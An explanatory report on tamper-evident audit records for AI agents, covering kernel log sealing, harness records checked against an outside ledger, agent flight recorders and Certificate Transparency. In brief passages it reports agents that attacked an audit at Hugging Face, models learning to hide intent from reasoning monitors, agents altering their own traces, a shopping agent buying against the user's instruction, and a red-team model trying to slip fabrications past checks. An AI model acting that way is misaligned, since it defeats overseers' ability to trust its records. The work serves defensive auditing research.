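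*Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (2026) models groups of agents and argues that agents who believe an audit exists and can reach it have every reason to attack it. Its example is the July 2026 incident in which AI agents broke into Hugging Face. By its account, the agents carried out the whole attack even though nobody was performing the check that the attack was meant to defeat. The paper favors raising agents' perceived risk of detection, for instance with honeytokens, which are false records that alert the defenders when someone uses them. Its model treats this risk as a known constant, so it doesn't cover agents that are unsure whether any honeytokens exist.

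### Where trust has to stop

People have to install the gateway, write the network rule and choose the witnesses. If each of these steps depends on someone following a procedure, a sceptic can say that structural safeguards are only procedural safeguards applied earlier, during setup.

Ghanem and Al-Bander assume that nobody has compromised the outside witness or the hardware that certifies the code. None of their grades protects against a failure of that hardware. They also mention a package of safety rules that shipped with most of its rules silently switched off. Sterling proves theorems about an idealised program, but warns that real software has bugs and recommends a separate layer to watch for the behaviour that the proof excludes.

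Even so, it matters whether the record depends on the model or on an engineer. An instruction to log every email works only if the model under examination follows it each time. If the model does so 99.9% of the time and sends 10,000 emails a month, about ten will be missing from the log, and the log won't show which. An engineer sets up the network rule once, and an auditor can inspect the setting and try to send an email around the gateway. She can't test every possible route, and a mistake in the setting could leave thousands of emails unlogged instead of ten. But a planted instruction that misleads the model doesn't also change the network rule, so the model and the rule are much less likely to fail together.

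An auditor has to trust some witnesses, but she doesn't have to trust the operator to choose them or to report what they signed. This reliance on trust would defeat the audit only if every chain of trust led back to the party being audited.

### Recorded reasoning and actual causes

Many models write out a chain of reasoning before they act, and a model provider could store it beyond the operator's reach. That record would show which text the model produced, but not that the text led to the action, because a model can write a plausible reason for something it would have done anyway. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* adds that training against a monitor that reads the reasoning can teach a model to hide its intent.

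An independent record can't overcome this objection, but the objection doesn't affect most audit claims. The model's reasons for sending the report don't change whether it went to a press address or whether someone had approved it. Tallam likewise limits the architecture to what agents do, not how models behave internally. Stored reasoning is still useful because an operator can't replace it with a better explanation after an accident. To find out whether the reasoning affected the action, an investigator would have to experiment on the model, for example by changing the text and seeing whether the action changes.

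### Costs and collusion

Every additional record needs storage, and someone has to investigate the mismatches. Jin, Sokol and Wagman's *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (2026) models a regulator whose AI flags more violations than its staff can review. In their model, partial spending on monitoring can produce congestion instead of deterrence, and the false-alarm rate matters as much as the detection rate. Durable records also create risks for the people whose data they contain, so Ghanem and Al-Bander would protect only the records an audit depends on.

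Much of the cost comes from review, though, and a firm can store records without reading them right away. It can capture every email at one gateway, send out a short checkpoint and examine a random sample. If Gans and Holden are right, a small sample may be enough as long as the evidence survives. An agent that can make payments probably justifies this much spending, but one that only drafts internal notes may not justify even that.

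Adding parties also increases the number who could collude. Ghanem and Al-Bander assume there is no collusion outside the channels that their grades cover, so their scheme does not estimate that risk. Still, an operator that keeps the only record can falsify it alone, while an operator that shares the task must persuade every other keeper. A witness that earns most of its income from the operator may be easy to persuade.

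Businesses on opposite sides of a transaction are better placed to record it, since each has its own reasons to keep an accurate record. Fortune (2026) describes an AI shopping agent that has a valid payment token even though the user has told it to search and not buy. Only the agent's provider knows about the restriction, so the retailer completes the sale. Fortune's remedy includes task-specific limits, a check before each action, and linked records in which later changes are detectable. A draft architecture submitted to the IETF would have each participant write its own audit records and pass along the information that links them, with independent third-party logging as an option. The provider could then hide an unauthorised purchase only if the retailer falsified its own sales records.

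## Experiments with operating-system audit logs

A firm that wants to record its AI agent's actions from outside the agent can use the operating system it already has. The kernel, the core of the operating system, controls the machine's files, memory and network connections. To open a file, start another program or send data, a program must make a request to the kernel, known as a system call. The kernel can log these calls whether or not the program keeps its own log, and a program without administrator rights can't access the entries.

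An intruder who gains administrator rights can tamper with the operating system's audit logs. *HARDLOG* (Ahmad, Lee and Peinado, 2022) cites a finding that investigators saw signs of log tampering in 72% of the attacks they looked into.

### The delay before sealing

On Linux, an entry normally reaches the log like this:

1. A program makes a system call, and the kernel writes an entry that describes it.
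2. The kernel puts the entry in a queue in memory and lets the program carry on.
3. A separate logging program collects entries from the queue, seals them if it has a scheme for doing so, and stores them.

The kernel doesn't wait for step 3, because waiting would slow down every program on the machine. Paccagnella, Liao and colleagues (2020) found in *Logging to the Danger Zone* that an entry spends 25 to 250 milliseconds in the queue. Hoang, Wu and Yuan report in *Faster Yet Safer* that the delay grows with the load.

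Forward integrity protects only entries that the machine sealed before a takeover. If an intruder takes control while the entries about the break-in are still queued, he can change them, and the logging program will then seal the false version. He has to be quick, but in *Sealing the Window*, Mishra and Sekar found that the three fastest of 15 recent ways to gain full control of a Linux machine took only 8 to 15 milliseconds.

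To fix this, Paccagnella and colleagues have the kernel seal each entry in step 1, before it joins the queue. An intruder can still delete the entry later, but he can't change it without being detected.

### Three ways to seal in the kernel

The KennyLoggings system puts a separate tag on every entry and replaces the key each time, as Schneier and Kelsey's scheme does, so an auditor can tell which entry somebody changed. An intruder can still delete the newest entries without detection, so Hoang and colleagues say the system needs an extra measure, such as having the machine seal a known message just before each audit.

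Sealing adds 340 nanoseconds to each event. To keep sealing that fast, KennyLoggings computes 200,000 keys in advance and holds them in kernel memory. Hoang and colleagues object that such a large secret is exposed to side-channel attacks, which infer a secret from indirect clues such as the timing of memory accesses.

Their own system, QuickLog2, stores no tags with the entries. It keeps one running tag for the whole log, as Ma and Tsudik proposed, but combines the tags with exclusive-or instead of a hash:

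Tᵢ = Tᵢ₋₁ ⊕ MAC(Kᵢ, mᵢ)

Exclusive-or takes almost no time, but it gives the same result in any order, so if two entries shared a key, an intruder could swap them and the running tag would still match. QuickLog2 prevents this by giving every entry its own key. To delete entry 1,000, an intruder would have to remove that entry's tag from T₁₀₀₀, but he can't compute the tag because the machine has erased K₁₀₀₀. In Hoang and colleagues' tests, sealing a 256-byte entry took 205 nanoseconds with QuickLog2 and 362 with KennyLoggings.

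Nitro, the system by Zhao and colleagues, also keeps a running tag. The auditor can't locate a change from a single running tag, so Nitro periodically stores an encrypted copy of the tag in the log. Suppose it does so every 1,000 entries and an intruder later changes entry 3,400. When the auditor recomputes the tags from the entries she received, those at 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 match the stored copies and the one at 4,000 doesn't, so she can still rely on the first 3,000 entries.

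Nitro runs on eBPF, a Linux facility that checks small programs for safety and loads them into the kernel, so installing Nitro doesn't require rebuilding the kernel. Each processor core has its own key and running tag, so all the cores can seal entries at once. Mishra and Sekar point out that this protects the order of entries only within each core. That could matter if an auditor needs to know whether an approval came before the email it covers and the two events happened on different cores.

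| System | What an auditor learns from a failed check | Deletion of the newest entries | Secret in kernel memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| KennyLoggings | Which entries changed | Undetected without an extra measure | 3.2 megabytes |
| QuickLog2 | That something changed | Detected | 48 bytes |
| Nitro | The last stored tag before the change | Detected | About 1.2 kilobytes on 36 cores |

### Nitro's tests

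Zhao and colleagues ran Nitro on virtual machines with 36 logical cores and 300 gigabytes of memory, and logged 68 kinds of system call. Seven stress tests, including a simulated mail server and the compilation of the Linux kernel, produced log entries at a very high rate. A second set used everyday programs such as a web browser. They repeated each experiment 30 times and measured the extra processor time:

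overhead = (time with logging − time without logging) / time without logging

By this measure, QuickLog2's overhead ranged from 15.9% to 895.1%. At the upper end, a job that normally takes one minute of processor time takes almost ten with QuickLog2. Zhao and colleagues report that Nitro performed 10 to 25 times better than existing systems on the stress tests and 2 to 10 times better on the everyday programs. QuickLog2 was the only earlier tamper-evident system in these tests. Zhao and colleagues left out KennyLoggings because QuickLog2 had already outperformed it.

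They also tested which of their changes produced the improvement. At the heaviest load, giving each core its own key and tag accounted for about 80% of the variation in running time, and moving entries out of memory less often accounted for most of the rest.

Nitro's designers made these measurements of their own system. Mishra and Sekar, who built a rival called WinSeal, independently tested QuickLog2 and KennyLoggings. Under heavy load, both systems had overhead of 500% or more with one core in use, reaching about 3,000% with eight. Both let only one core seal at a time, so on a busy machine the others have to wait. With the lighter loads from the original papers, overhead was around 10%, close to the published figures, so those figures seem to be correct for quiet machines. Mishra and Sekar didn't test Nitro, so their results support its designers' criticism of QuickLog2 but not the figures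 for Nitro itself.

### Entries lost under load

A logging system drops some entries when they arrive faster than it can store them. Zhao and colleagues measured the share of log data lost in each stress test. They compared Nitro with QuickLog2 and with eAudit, a fast Linux recorder that doesn't seal its entries. They also built a version of eAudit that includes Nitro's sealing.

| System | Log data lost, from best to worst stress test |
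|---|---|
| QuickLog2 | 31% to 98% |
| eAudit with Nitro's sealing | 10% to 52% |
| eAudit | 0% to 5% |
| Nitro | 0% to 2% |

Zhao and colleagues attribute losses of 31% to 98% to "other logging systems", but that whole range comes from QuickLog2. The system in the second row uses the same cryptography as Nitro and still loses up to half the log, so most of Nitro's advantage over it must come from how Nitro buffers entries and shares the work among cores.

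A log entry that the machine dropped is as useless to an auditor as one that an intruder deleted. Paccagnella and colleagues' test attack produced 176 log events. If a system lost 98% of its entries at random, three or four of those events would remain, and if it lost 2%, about 172 would. Real losses come in bursts, so a short attack at a busy moment might leave no entries. Dropped entries also undermine an audit claim about every email, because one missing entry is enough to make the claim undecidable.

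If the kernel drops an event before sealing it, the remaining entries still pass every check, while losing an entry after sealing makes the check fail as tampering would. In KennyLoggings and QuickLog2, the key changes with every entry, so according to Mishra and Sekar a single lost entry makes all later ones impossible to verify. WinSeal instead numbers the entries and ties each key to a number, so an auditor can see which entries are missing and still check the rest. Mishra and Sekar concede that someone without administrator rights could deliberately overload the machine to cause such gaps. They leave administrators to decide whether to treat a gap as a sign of attack.

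Some systems also omit entries by design. Nitro-R, a variant of Nitro, drops events repeated within about a second, such as a program's repeated reads of one file. This removed 88% of redundant entries in the stress tests. Zhao and colleagues say that Nitro-R is the only system with zero loss, but they count only the entries it is designed to keep. They recommend plain Nitro for banks and government.

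### Recorders in separate hardware

A seal can't bring back entries that an intruder deleted. It can also raise a false alarm, because a crash may wipe a tag from memory before the machine stores it. Both problems shrink if entries quickly reach a place that the operating system can't alter. WinSeal sends them to a remote server, usually within 5 milliseconds, with an overhead of 9.5%, or 15% if it also seals them.

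Nitro holds entries in memory for up to about a second. If another machine collects the log, a longer delay lets an intruder erase more entries before they are sent. Nitro's designers argue that the delay makes no difference, since an intruder with full control could delete the entries from the disk anyway, but that is correct only for a log that stays on the machine.

HardLog, by Ahmad and colleagues, stores the log on a small computer attached to the machine by USB. Sending every entry separately would be too slow, because in their measurements large messages moved up to 78 times as much data per second as small ones. Instead, the machine waits for all earlier entries to reach the device before it starts a program or changes a permission. Other entries arrive within 15 milliseconds. HardLog slowed a range of programs by 6.3% on average.

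Two of the break-in methods that Mishra and Sekar timed took less than 15 milliseconds. HardLog may still catch them, since most attacks involve starting a program or changing a permission, which makes the machine wait. An auditor has to trust the device's maker and whoever may delete old logs from it. HardLog lets the firm's administrators delete old logs, so it offers little protection if the administrators are the suspects.

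Gandhi, Banerjee and colleagues found that existing recorders were so slow that they never produced entries for most of the events in an attack. Their system, OmniLog, interrupts each system call and copies the entry into memory that the processor keeps out of the operating system's reach, which eliminates the delay. Mishra and Sekar estimate from published figures that OmniLog's overhead is about 10% of the overhead of auditd, the standard Linux recorder, compared with 56% for HardLog and 3.3% for WinSeal. These figures are rough because the workloads differed. *The HitchHiker's Guide to High-Assurance System Observability Protection with Efficient Permission Switches* (2024) describes a system that avoids the interruptions by withdrawing the operating system's access to whole blocks of entries at a fixed deadline. Both systems require the auditor to trust the processor's manufacturer and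 the small program that controls the protected memory.

**Trusted append-only memory (A2M)** gives a machine a small trusted memory that can add entries but not change them, and that signs statements about its contents. It helps a group of machines reach agreement when some may send false information, because such a machine can no longer show different versions of its history to different machines. Zhang (2026), in *Right to History*, reports that with A2M, one well-known agreement protocol could tolerate faults in nearly half of the machines instead of nearly a third, with about 4% overhead. Everyone in the group has to trust the maker of the memory.

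**Enclaves with remote attestation.** An enclave is a part of the processor and memory in which code runs isolated from the operating system. In remote attestation, the processor hashes the code in the enclave and signs the result with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. A remote auditor checks the signature and compares the hash with that of code she has reviewed. The logging systems SGX-Log and Custos keep their sealing code in an enclave. Ahmad and colleagues rate the slowdown of such systems as low to medium. But an ordinary program still has to deliver the entries to the enclave, so the delay before sealing remains, as Mishra and Sekar note.

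The auditor also has to trust the manufacturer's design, and Abela and colleagues cite practical attacks on enclaves from Intel, AMD and ARM. They trace the weakness to circuits that the protected code shares with everything else on the chip. A separate security chip avoids this sharing but is slower.

### A machine that was faulty from the start

In all these experiments, the machine works as intended until an intruder takes it over. Ahmad and colleagues assume that nobody has hidden malicious software in the operating system beforehand, and they ignore any entry written after the takeover. Mishra and Sekar assume that no intruder has full control when logging begins or for a few seconds afterwards. Under those conditions, the tests are good evidence that a machine can, with acceptable overhead, protect the entries it wrote before an intruder took over.

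These experiments do not cover an operator who changed the kernel before the first log entry. Such a kernel could skip every system call from one program and seal the rest correctly, and the log would still pass verification under KennyLoggings, QuickLog2 and Nitro. HardLog would store the same incomplete log on its device. Attestation could expose the change if it covered the kernel as well as the enclave, but only to an auditor who knew what the correct code was. Zhang concludes that protection from someone with full control of the machine would require an enclave, remote attestation and outside checkpoints together.

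If the agent is faulty but the kernel is uncompromised, the kernel's log is much more useful. The agent can write "report sent to lawyers" in its own log without affecting the kernel's record that its software opened the report and sent data to the mail gateway. However, Zhang points out that a log of system calls doesn't show what an agent's actions meant. Mail software usually encrypts a message before passing it to the kernel, so an auditor who wants to know the recipient still needs the gateway's log.

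## Experiments with the records of AI agents

A kernel's log can show that an agent's software opened a report and sent data somewhere, but the user's instructions and the model's replies are in the harness's record. Two 2026 experiments on such records seem to contradict each other.

In *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty*, Fernandez (2026) tested a log of people's decisions about whether a halted agent could continue. Each entry carries an authentication code, which the log's writer computes from a secret key, the entry's number and content, and the previous entry's code. Fernandez tampered with ten-entry logs in five ways, 100 times each: changing a field in a middle entry, deleting the middle entry, swapping the first two entries, replacing a code with random characters, and forging the first entry's code and copying the forgery into the second entry so that the two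 still matched. Checking the log revealed all 500 edits.

In one experiment, Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to the record that aider, a coding agent, keeps of its own runs, then changed aider's software so that it wrote false records. In 14 runs, aider left out the model's reply. In another 14, it added a statement that every test had passed, which the model had never written. The hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

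Both results are right, because Fernandez tested integrity while Dai and colleagues tested completeness and truth. Fernandez edited entries that were already sealed, without the key. Aider falsified its record before hashing it, so the chain was valid from the start. A secret key wouldn't have helped, because a harness that seals its own log has to hold the key.

Both outcomes were largely predictable. If the authentication code is sound, all five edits must fail the check, so the 500 trials mainly show that Fernandez's program has no obvious bug. None of the five edits deleted the newest entries, which would have left a shorter but valid chain.

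Fernandez's system protects decisions from the software that logs them. The software summarizes the agent's state at the time it halted, and a person signs the summary and the decision together, using a private key that the software doesn't have. Fernandez tried nine kinds of attack on each of 200 signed decisions, and the verifier rejected all 1,800 attempts. A harness that logged its own automatic answers as a user's approvals couldn't make these signatures, but it could still supply a false summary, which the person would sign in good faith.

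### Records with gaps that nobody planned

Dai and colleagues also placed each of the sixteen frameworks they audited on a five-step scale. The bottom step is for software that keeps no lasting record, or that rewrites or deletes its record in normal use. The next is for software that writes an append-only record itself, with or without adding a checksum. Every higher step requires a second writer outside the software. Fourteen frameworks were on the bottom step, aider and deepseek-harness were one step up, and none was higher. The audit covers only frameworks with public source code, so it leaves out products such as Claude Code.

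SWE-agent refuses replies that contain an invalid argument or several tool calls, and it leaves refused replies out of its record. Tool calls that the model had made were missing from 19 of 28 SWE-agent records with GPT-5.5 and 13 of 28 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, so the size of the problem depends on how a model phrases its requests. Dai and colleagues hadn't modified SWE-agent in either case.

SWE-agent didn't carry out the refused calls, so these gaps hid requests rather than actions, but an auditor may need to see the requests too. Dai and colleagues ran five harnesses and found that 33 of the 365 records would mislead a reader although nobody had altered them. Nearly all 33 came from SWE-agent.

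### How much a reader can tell

The largest part of the study tests what somebody who wasn't present can learn from a record. The five harnesses worked on fourteen coding tasks, for at most seven minutes per run. Eight tasks recreate failures from production systems in small programs, and six come from SWE-bench Verified, a standard collection of real software bugs. Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each drove 140 runs, and GPT-5.5 drove 84 on three of the harnesses.

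The readers were three AI models and a panel of human volunteers. They received the harness's record and two items that the harness hadn't written: the output of the failing test before the run and the changes to the code at the end.

In the runs that Sonnet 5 drove, the readers usually identified the fault the agent had worked on. Sonnet 5 named it in 91% of runs, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 81% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 74%, but none of the three named it in more than 17% when given only the final code. Five human readers, deciding by majority, named it in 11 of 14 runs. When Dai and colleagues replaced the harness's record with their sandbox's own capture of the run, Sonnet 5 still named the fault in 86% of runs.

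The models were much worse at judging their own evidence. They had to quote the passages that supported their answers and say whether each was corroborated, meaning not in the agent's own words. A fixed rule then determined who had written each passage. This standard of corroboration is lenient because it accepts tool output that the harness itself saved.

| Reader | Share of quotations corroborated, according to the reader | According to the rule | Share written outside the harness |
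|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 87% | 69% | 22% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96% | 41% | 16% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 94% | 48% | 16% |

The share of quotations that didn't appear in the material ranged from 4% for Sonnet 5 to 15% for DeepSeek. Before the GPT-5.5 runs, Dai and colleagues predicted that Sonnet 5 would again overstate its corroborated share by at least 10 percentage points, and it overstated it by 30. Human annotators checked the rule on 100 quotations and agreed with it on 82. When they disagreed with the rule about who had written a passage, they were usually stricter, so the models may overrate their evidence by slightly more than the table shows. A model will often give an unreliable yes when an auditor asks whether a claim is supported by anything beyond the agent's own statements.

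Dai and colleagues tested whether readers notice tampering. They copied 115 records and removed, rewrote or added something in one place in each copy. Before testing readers, they revised their editing script until Sonnet 5, shown both versions side by side, could no longer identify the altered one significantly more often than chance, so the results apply to careful tampering. Each reader then saw one version at a time.

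| Reader | Altered copies flagged | Clean originals flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Human panel, majority of three | 37% | 10% |

Gemini caught the most alterations, but it also flagged two in five clean records. If somebody has altered one record in ten, a record that Sonnet 5 flags has about a 51% chance of being altered, compared with about 18% for one that Gemini flags. Sonnet 5's flags are therefore more reliable, but it misses half the alterations, and a record it passes still has about a 6% chance of being altered.

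Readers found omissions especially hard to detect. Dai and colleagues showed Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek the false aider records, mixed with honest ones, and asked directly whether each was a faithful account of the run. Sonnet 5 called 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply unfaithful, but also 5 of 13 honest ones. DeepSeek called 8 of the 14 records with a missing reply unfaithful, and 11 of 14 honest ones.

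The models did better on the added sentence about passing tests, which Sonnet 5 challenged in all 14 records and DeepSeek in 11. They had a clue, because the sentence described a test run whose output appeared nowhere in the record. But when Dai and colleagues asked only what had happened in the run, Sonnet 5 quoted the sentence as the agent's report all 14 times. A missing reply may leave no such clue, and in that case Zhao's same-records lemma implies that a reader cannot be certain whether a reply is missing.

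### A second writer

Dai and colleagues keep a second record, which they call the ledger, both where the harness calls the model and where it acts on its surroundings:

1. Every request to the model and every reply passes through a proxy, a relay program that stores a copy.
2. Another program in the sandbox logs each process that starts and each file that changes. It also logs exit codes, the numbers with which finished programs report success or failure.
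3. Both write to a hash-chained table that they can add to but not edit. A public service timestamps the latest hash, which gives the ledger an outside checkpoint.
4. After the run, a program splits the harness's record into units. A unit is one piece of model text, the arguments of one tool call, or one tool output.
5. The program compares the units with the ledger in both directions. If the ledger has a unit that the record lacks, the harness left it out. If the record has a unit that the ledger lacks, the harness invented or rewrote it.

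In the aider test, the ledger contained the model's real reply and nothing after it, so no ledger entry matched the sentence about passing tests. The two comparisons detected all 28 false records that the hash chain had accepted.

The comparison doesn't depend on anybody's judgement of whether a record looks right. Apart from one short rule for each record format, the whole mechanism takes about 230 lines of code. Dai and colleagues tested it under increasingly realistic conditions:

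| Records | Altered records reported | Clean records flagged as containing something invented or rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 runs, with the original available for comparison | 98 of 115 | Not measurable |
| DeepSeek runs, one unseen record at a time | 109 of 115 | 37 of 115, or 1 of 115 with later exemptions |
| GPT-5.5 runs, with all rules fixed beforehand | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |

Most of the misses in the first row came from SWE-agent's format, which Dai and colleagues could check only for omissions at that stage.

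These figures are far better than the readers', partly because the readers who looked for alterations never saw the ledger. Dai and colleagues didn't test whether a model could find alterations with it. They did give readers the ledger for the question about the fault, which changed the success rate on the Sonnet 5 runs by no more than about two points. A ledger seems most useful when a program compares it with the record line by line.

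### False alarms

The 37 false alarms in the second row come from things that a harness legitimately writes but never sends to the model. The most common is the output of the last tool in a run, which never passes through the proxy because the run ends before the harness sends it back to the model.

Dai and colleagues had listed this exemption in advance for one record format and extended it to two more after reading the records. With all the later exemptions, the checks flagged only one clean record. That figure is too favorable because the researchers had adjusted some of the rules to the records they were testing. With only the exemptions named in advance, the checks flagged about a third of clean records, compared with 5% for Sonnet 5.

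The GPT-5.5 test removes this doubt for the harnesses it covers. Dai and colleagues fixed every rule and exemption before the first run, and the check for inventions and rewrites flagged none of the 84 clean records. When they compared clean records with the ledger of a different run, the check flagged all 199, so the rules weren't too loose to flag anything. The check for omissions flagged 15 of the 84 because SWE-agent had dropped calls, leaving real gaps in records that nobody had altered.

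The test shows that the rules still work when the model changes, but it used three harnesses whose behavior Dai and colleagues already knew. A firm that connects its own harness for the first time may see something closer to the 37 false alarms until someone works out what that harness itself writes to the record. Dai and colleagues later ran the two remaining harnesses, cline and opencode, under the same fixed rules. The check flagged none of 56 clean records, and the two checks together reported 52 of 56 alterations, but these formats were also familiar.

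Every exemption also leaves a gap in what the checks can detect. If someone rewrites the last tool output of a run, the exit code is the only thing in the ledger to compare it with. One of the two alterations that the checks missed in the GPT-5.5 test was of this kind.

### When the harness also misleads the model

A harness could send the model the same false information that it writes in its record. That information would then pass through the proxy, and the ledger's copy of the conversation would match the false record.

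Dai and colleagues built this case with a small program that intercepted test results and replaced each failure with a success, so the model never received the true result. Eleven of 14 runs had a failing result to change. The model side of the ledger contained the false line, which misled a reader who was given the ledger. The sandbox side had logged the test program's failing exit code, which exposed the substitution in all 11 runs. The sandbox side raised no alarm in 14 control runs. A proxy in front of the model would therefore not be enough by itself.

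The ledger also has to be out of the harness's reach. In the GPT-5.5 runs, the proxy was the only way out of the sandbox, and no other outside connection succeeded in any of the 84 runs. The operator who runs the sandbox is harder to guard against and can rewrite the ledger, so Dai and colleagues retrieved the model provider's stored copies of all 708 model calls from those runs. Every copy matched the ledger byte for byte, and the checks produced the same findings when run on the provider's copies.

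An auditor can use the provider's copies against an operator only if the provider keeps them, will release them and is independent of the operator. The copies also don't include exit codes or file changes, so they wouldn't expose a harness that gives the model false information.

In a final test, Dai and colleagues gave a model the rules of the checks and had it try to get fabrications past them. The original check missed 35 of 100 fabrications over two rounds. They finalized a repaired version before the second round, and it caught all 50 fabrications from that round but also flagged 2 of 21 clean records from cline. Other researchers reported in September 2026 that AI agents can alter their own traces, so a log needs protection from the agent as well as the harness.

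### Two recorders built for disputes

In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) built a recorder that intercepts an agent's tool calls. Each entry has eight fields, including the action the model proposed, the verdict of any policy check, a person's approval, the command that actually ran and what it changed. The recorder links the entries in a hash chain, groups every 100 entries into a Merkle tree and posts a root hash to a public blockchain.

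They tampered with an artificial log of 10,000 events at ten positions, and measured detection as they added each layer:

| Tampering | Plain log | With hash chain | With Merkle trees as well | With blockchain as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing an entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleting an entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Swapping entries | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Producing a second version of the log | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

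The hash chain detected changes everywhere except in the last entry of the log, the usual weak point of such chains. The Merkle tree detected changes there because the recorder had stored a hash of that entry when it closed the batch.

These percentages assume a fairly careless intruder. Someone with full control of the machine could edit an entry and recompute the hash chain and the Merkle trees. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore assume that the auditor has something the intruder can't alter, such as a root on the blockchain or an outside copy of the log. They detected a second version of the log by comparing it with the roots that the recorder had already published for the first. An operator who published nothing until a dispute began could choose which version to present.

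The protection adds little overhead. Recording an event took a median of about 48 microseconds, compared with 20 for a plain log, and used 512 bytes instead of 272. At assumed prices, anchoring 100,000 events would cost $2.30 on a low-cost network built on top of Ethereum, or $6,885 on Ethereum itself. If the agent produced one event a second, up to 100 seconds of entries would be not yet protected at any time.

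The separate fields also made searching easier. A text search for policy checks in the plain log returned 79 matches, only one of them relevant, while a search on the right field returned just that one. Bindschaedler and colleagues planted the failures and wrote the queries themselves, so the benefit in a real investigation may be smaller.

The paper explicitly excludes completeness from the recorder's goals. If an action bypasses the recorder, the recorder doesn't capture it, and nobody can tell from the log alone that an event is missing from within a batch. Most of the tests used artificial data, but they also included speed measurements on 38 events from real SWE-agent runs. If SWE-agent had dropped any replies from its saved records of those runs, the recorder would have sealed the incomplete records as they were. As a remedy, the paper suggests passing all tool calls through a gateway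 in attested hardware, but doesn't implement one.

Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026), in *NovaFabric*, tested both tamper detection and the completeness of the records. NovaFabric packs the record of a run into a signed and timestamped bundle and adds it to a Merkle log. Its verifier rejected all three kinds of tampering tested. The system also recorded every expected model call and every expected tool call made through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools.

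However, the records contained on average only 65% of what each test scenario should have produced, with a margin of about six points over ten scenarios. NovaFabric doesn't yet capture some categories of event. A bundle can therefore have a valid signature even when about a third of the expected evidence is missing. Seyedkazemi Ardebili could measure completeness because each scenario came with a list of the expected evidence, which an auditor of a real run usually doesn't have.

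By design, NovaFabric drops or summarises events when its local buffer is full or the collecting server is unreachable, because recording must never delay the agent. A mail gateway that holds each email until storage confirms the entry instead accepts delays to avoid such gaps. Because NovaFabric's records can have these gaps, they are a poor basis for a claim about every email.

Seyedkazemi Ardebili reports other weaknesses in NovaFabric. The system can replay a run from stored model replies, but only two of ten replays of runs with tools finished, because it doesn't yet substitute stored tool responses. The tests exposed six defects, one of which led to the withdrawal of a measurement. Anyone who holds the signing key can sign a false bundle, and no later check will detect it.

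### From short coding tasks to real disputes

All four papers are preprints, and in each the researchers tested a system they had built themselves. Dai and colleagues did the most to guard against choices that would favor their own system. They registered their experiments in advance and report that 45 of their 59 predictions for the later experiments held as written. They also report the predictions that failed.

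Their evidence comes from five harnesses and fourteen coding tasks of a few minutes each. An agent that works for days would produce far longer records and might use many more tools. Coding tasks also suit the second writer because the agent's actions are mostly processes and file changes inside one sandbox. If an agent sends an email through a remote service, the ledger shows the model's request and perhaps the program that carried it out, but not the delivery.

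The assumption of an honest operator matters most for audits, because in real incidents the operator is often also under investigation. Dai and colleagues describe their ledger as only a consistency check under the operator's control when the provider's copies are unavailable. Such a check is enough for a firm looking for faults in its own harness, but not for a regulator who suspects the firm.

One way around this is to have the services an agent uses keep the second record. Seyedkazemi Ardebili describes a recent design called Notarized Agents, in which each service signs a receipt for the calls it receives and publishes the encrypted receipt in a log that outside witnesses check. Neither the agent nor its operator would then control the evidence of those calls. But any service that didn't agree to issue receipts would leave a gap in the evidence.

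## How public append-only logs have performed

A website proves its identity with a certificate, a signed statement that ties the site's name to a public key. Under a system called Certificate Transparency, Chrome and several other browsers reject a certificate unless it comes with receipts from public append-only logs. Chrome has required these receipts for some certificates since January 2015, so there are years of evidence about what the logs reveal and how they fail.

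Certificate authorities issue website certificates and are supposed to check that each applicant controls the site. A browser accepts certificates from every authority on its list, so one careless authority can certify an impostor for any site. A 2011 break-in at the Dutch authority DigiNotar prompted the design of public logs in which site owners could look for certificates they hadn't requested.

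### How refusal enforces logging

A certificate normally reaches a browser like this:

1. The authority sends a draft of the certificate, with the same information as the final version, to several logs.
2. Each log returns a signed certificate timestamp (SCT), which is a promise to publish the certificate within a fixed period, traditionally 24 hours.
3. The authority embeds the SCTs in the certificate and gives it to the site's owner.
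4. When somebody visits the site, the browser checks the SCTs and refuses to connect if there are too few.
5. Monitors download the logs and alert site owners to new certificates for their names.

Google's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy* requires SCTs from two logs for a certificate that lasts up to 180 days and from three for a longer one. At least two different operators must run those logs, and at least one of the logs must still be in good standing when Chrome checks. *Certificate Transparency is now enforced in Firefox on desktop platforms* (Keeler, 2025) reports that Firefox began enforcing a similar rule on desktop computers in February 2025. Firefox accepts the logs on Chrome's list, so Mozilla relies on Google's judgement about which logs are sound.

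Google's policy doesn't forbid a certificate authority from issuing unlogged certificates, but Chrome won't accept them. An authority can therefore still sign one in secret, though it gains little if the intended victims use browsers that enforce logging.

This gets around Zhao's corollary on coverage, the problem that no independent record would show one extra action. Nobody can show that an authority logged every certificate it signed, but Chrome can ensure that every certificate it accepts carries promises from at least two operators, because it checks each one at the moment of use. This narrower claim excludes secret certificates but still covers the certificates that could harm Chrome's users.

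The check has some gaps. Chrome stops enforcing the rule if it hasn't received an updated list of logs for 70 days, since an old list would make it reject certificates from newer logs. Mozilla's *145.0 Firefox for Android Release* (2025) announced enforcement on phones, but a user of that version says in an unconfirmed bug report, *CT not enforced if no SCTs is sent*, that it still opened a test site with no SCTs. Many programs other than browsers don't check for SCTs at all. Google's *Upcoming changes for applications using Chrome's CT Log Lists* says that other applications may not use Chrome's list for enforcement, and updates to the list have broken apps that used it.

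### Symantec's own audit and the public logs

On 14 September 2015, a certificate authority owned by the security company Symantec issued a draft certificate for google.com that Google hadn't requested. Four days later, *Improved Digital Certificate Security* (Somogyi and Eijdenberg, 2015) reported that Google had found it in the public logs. The certificate came from an internal test at Symantec and was valid for one day.

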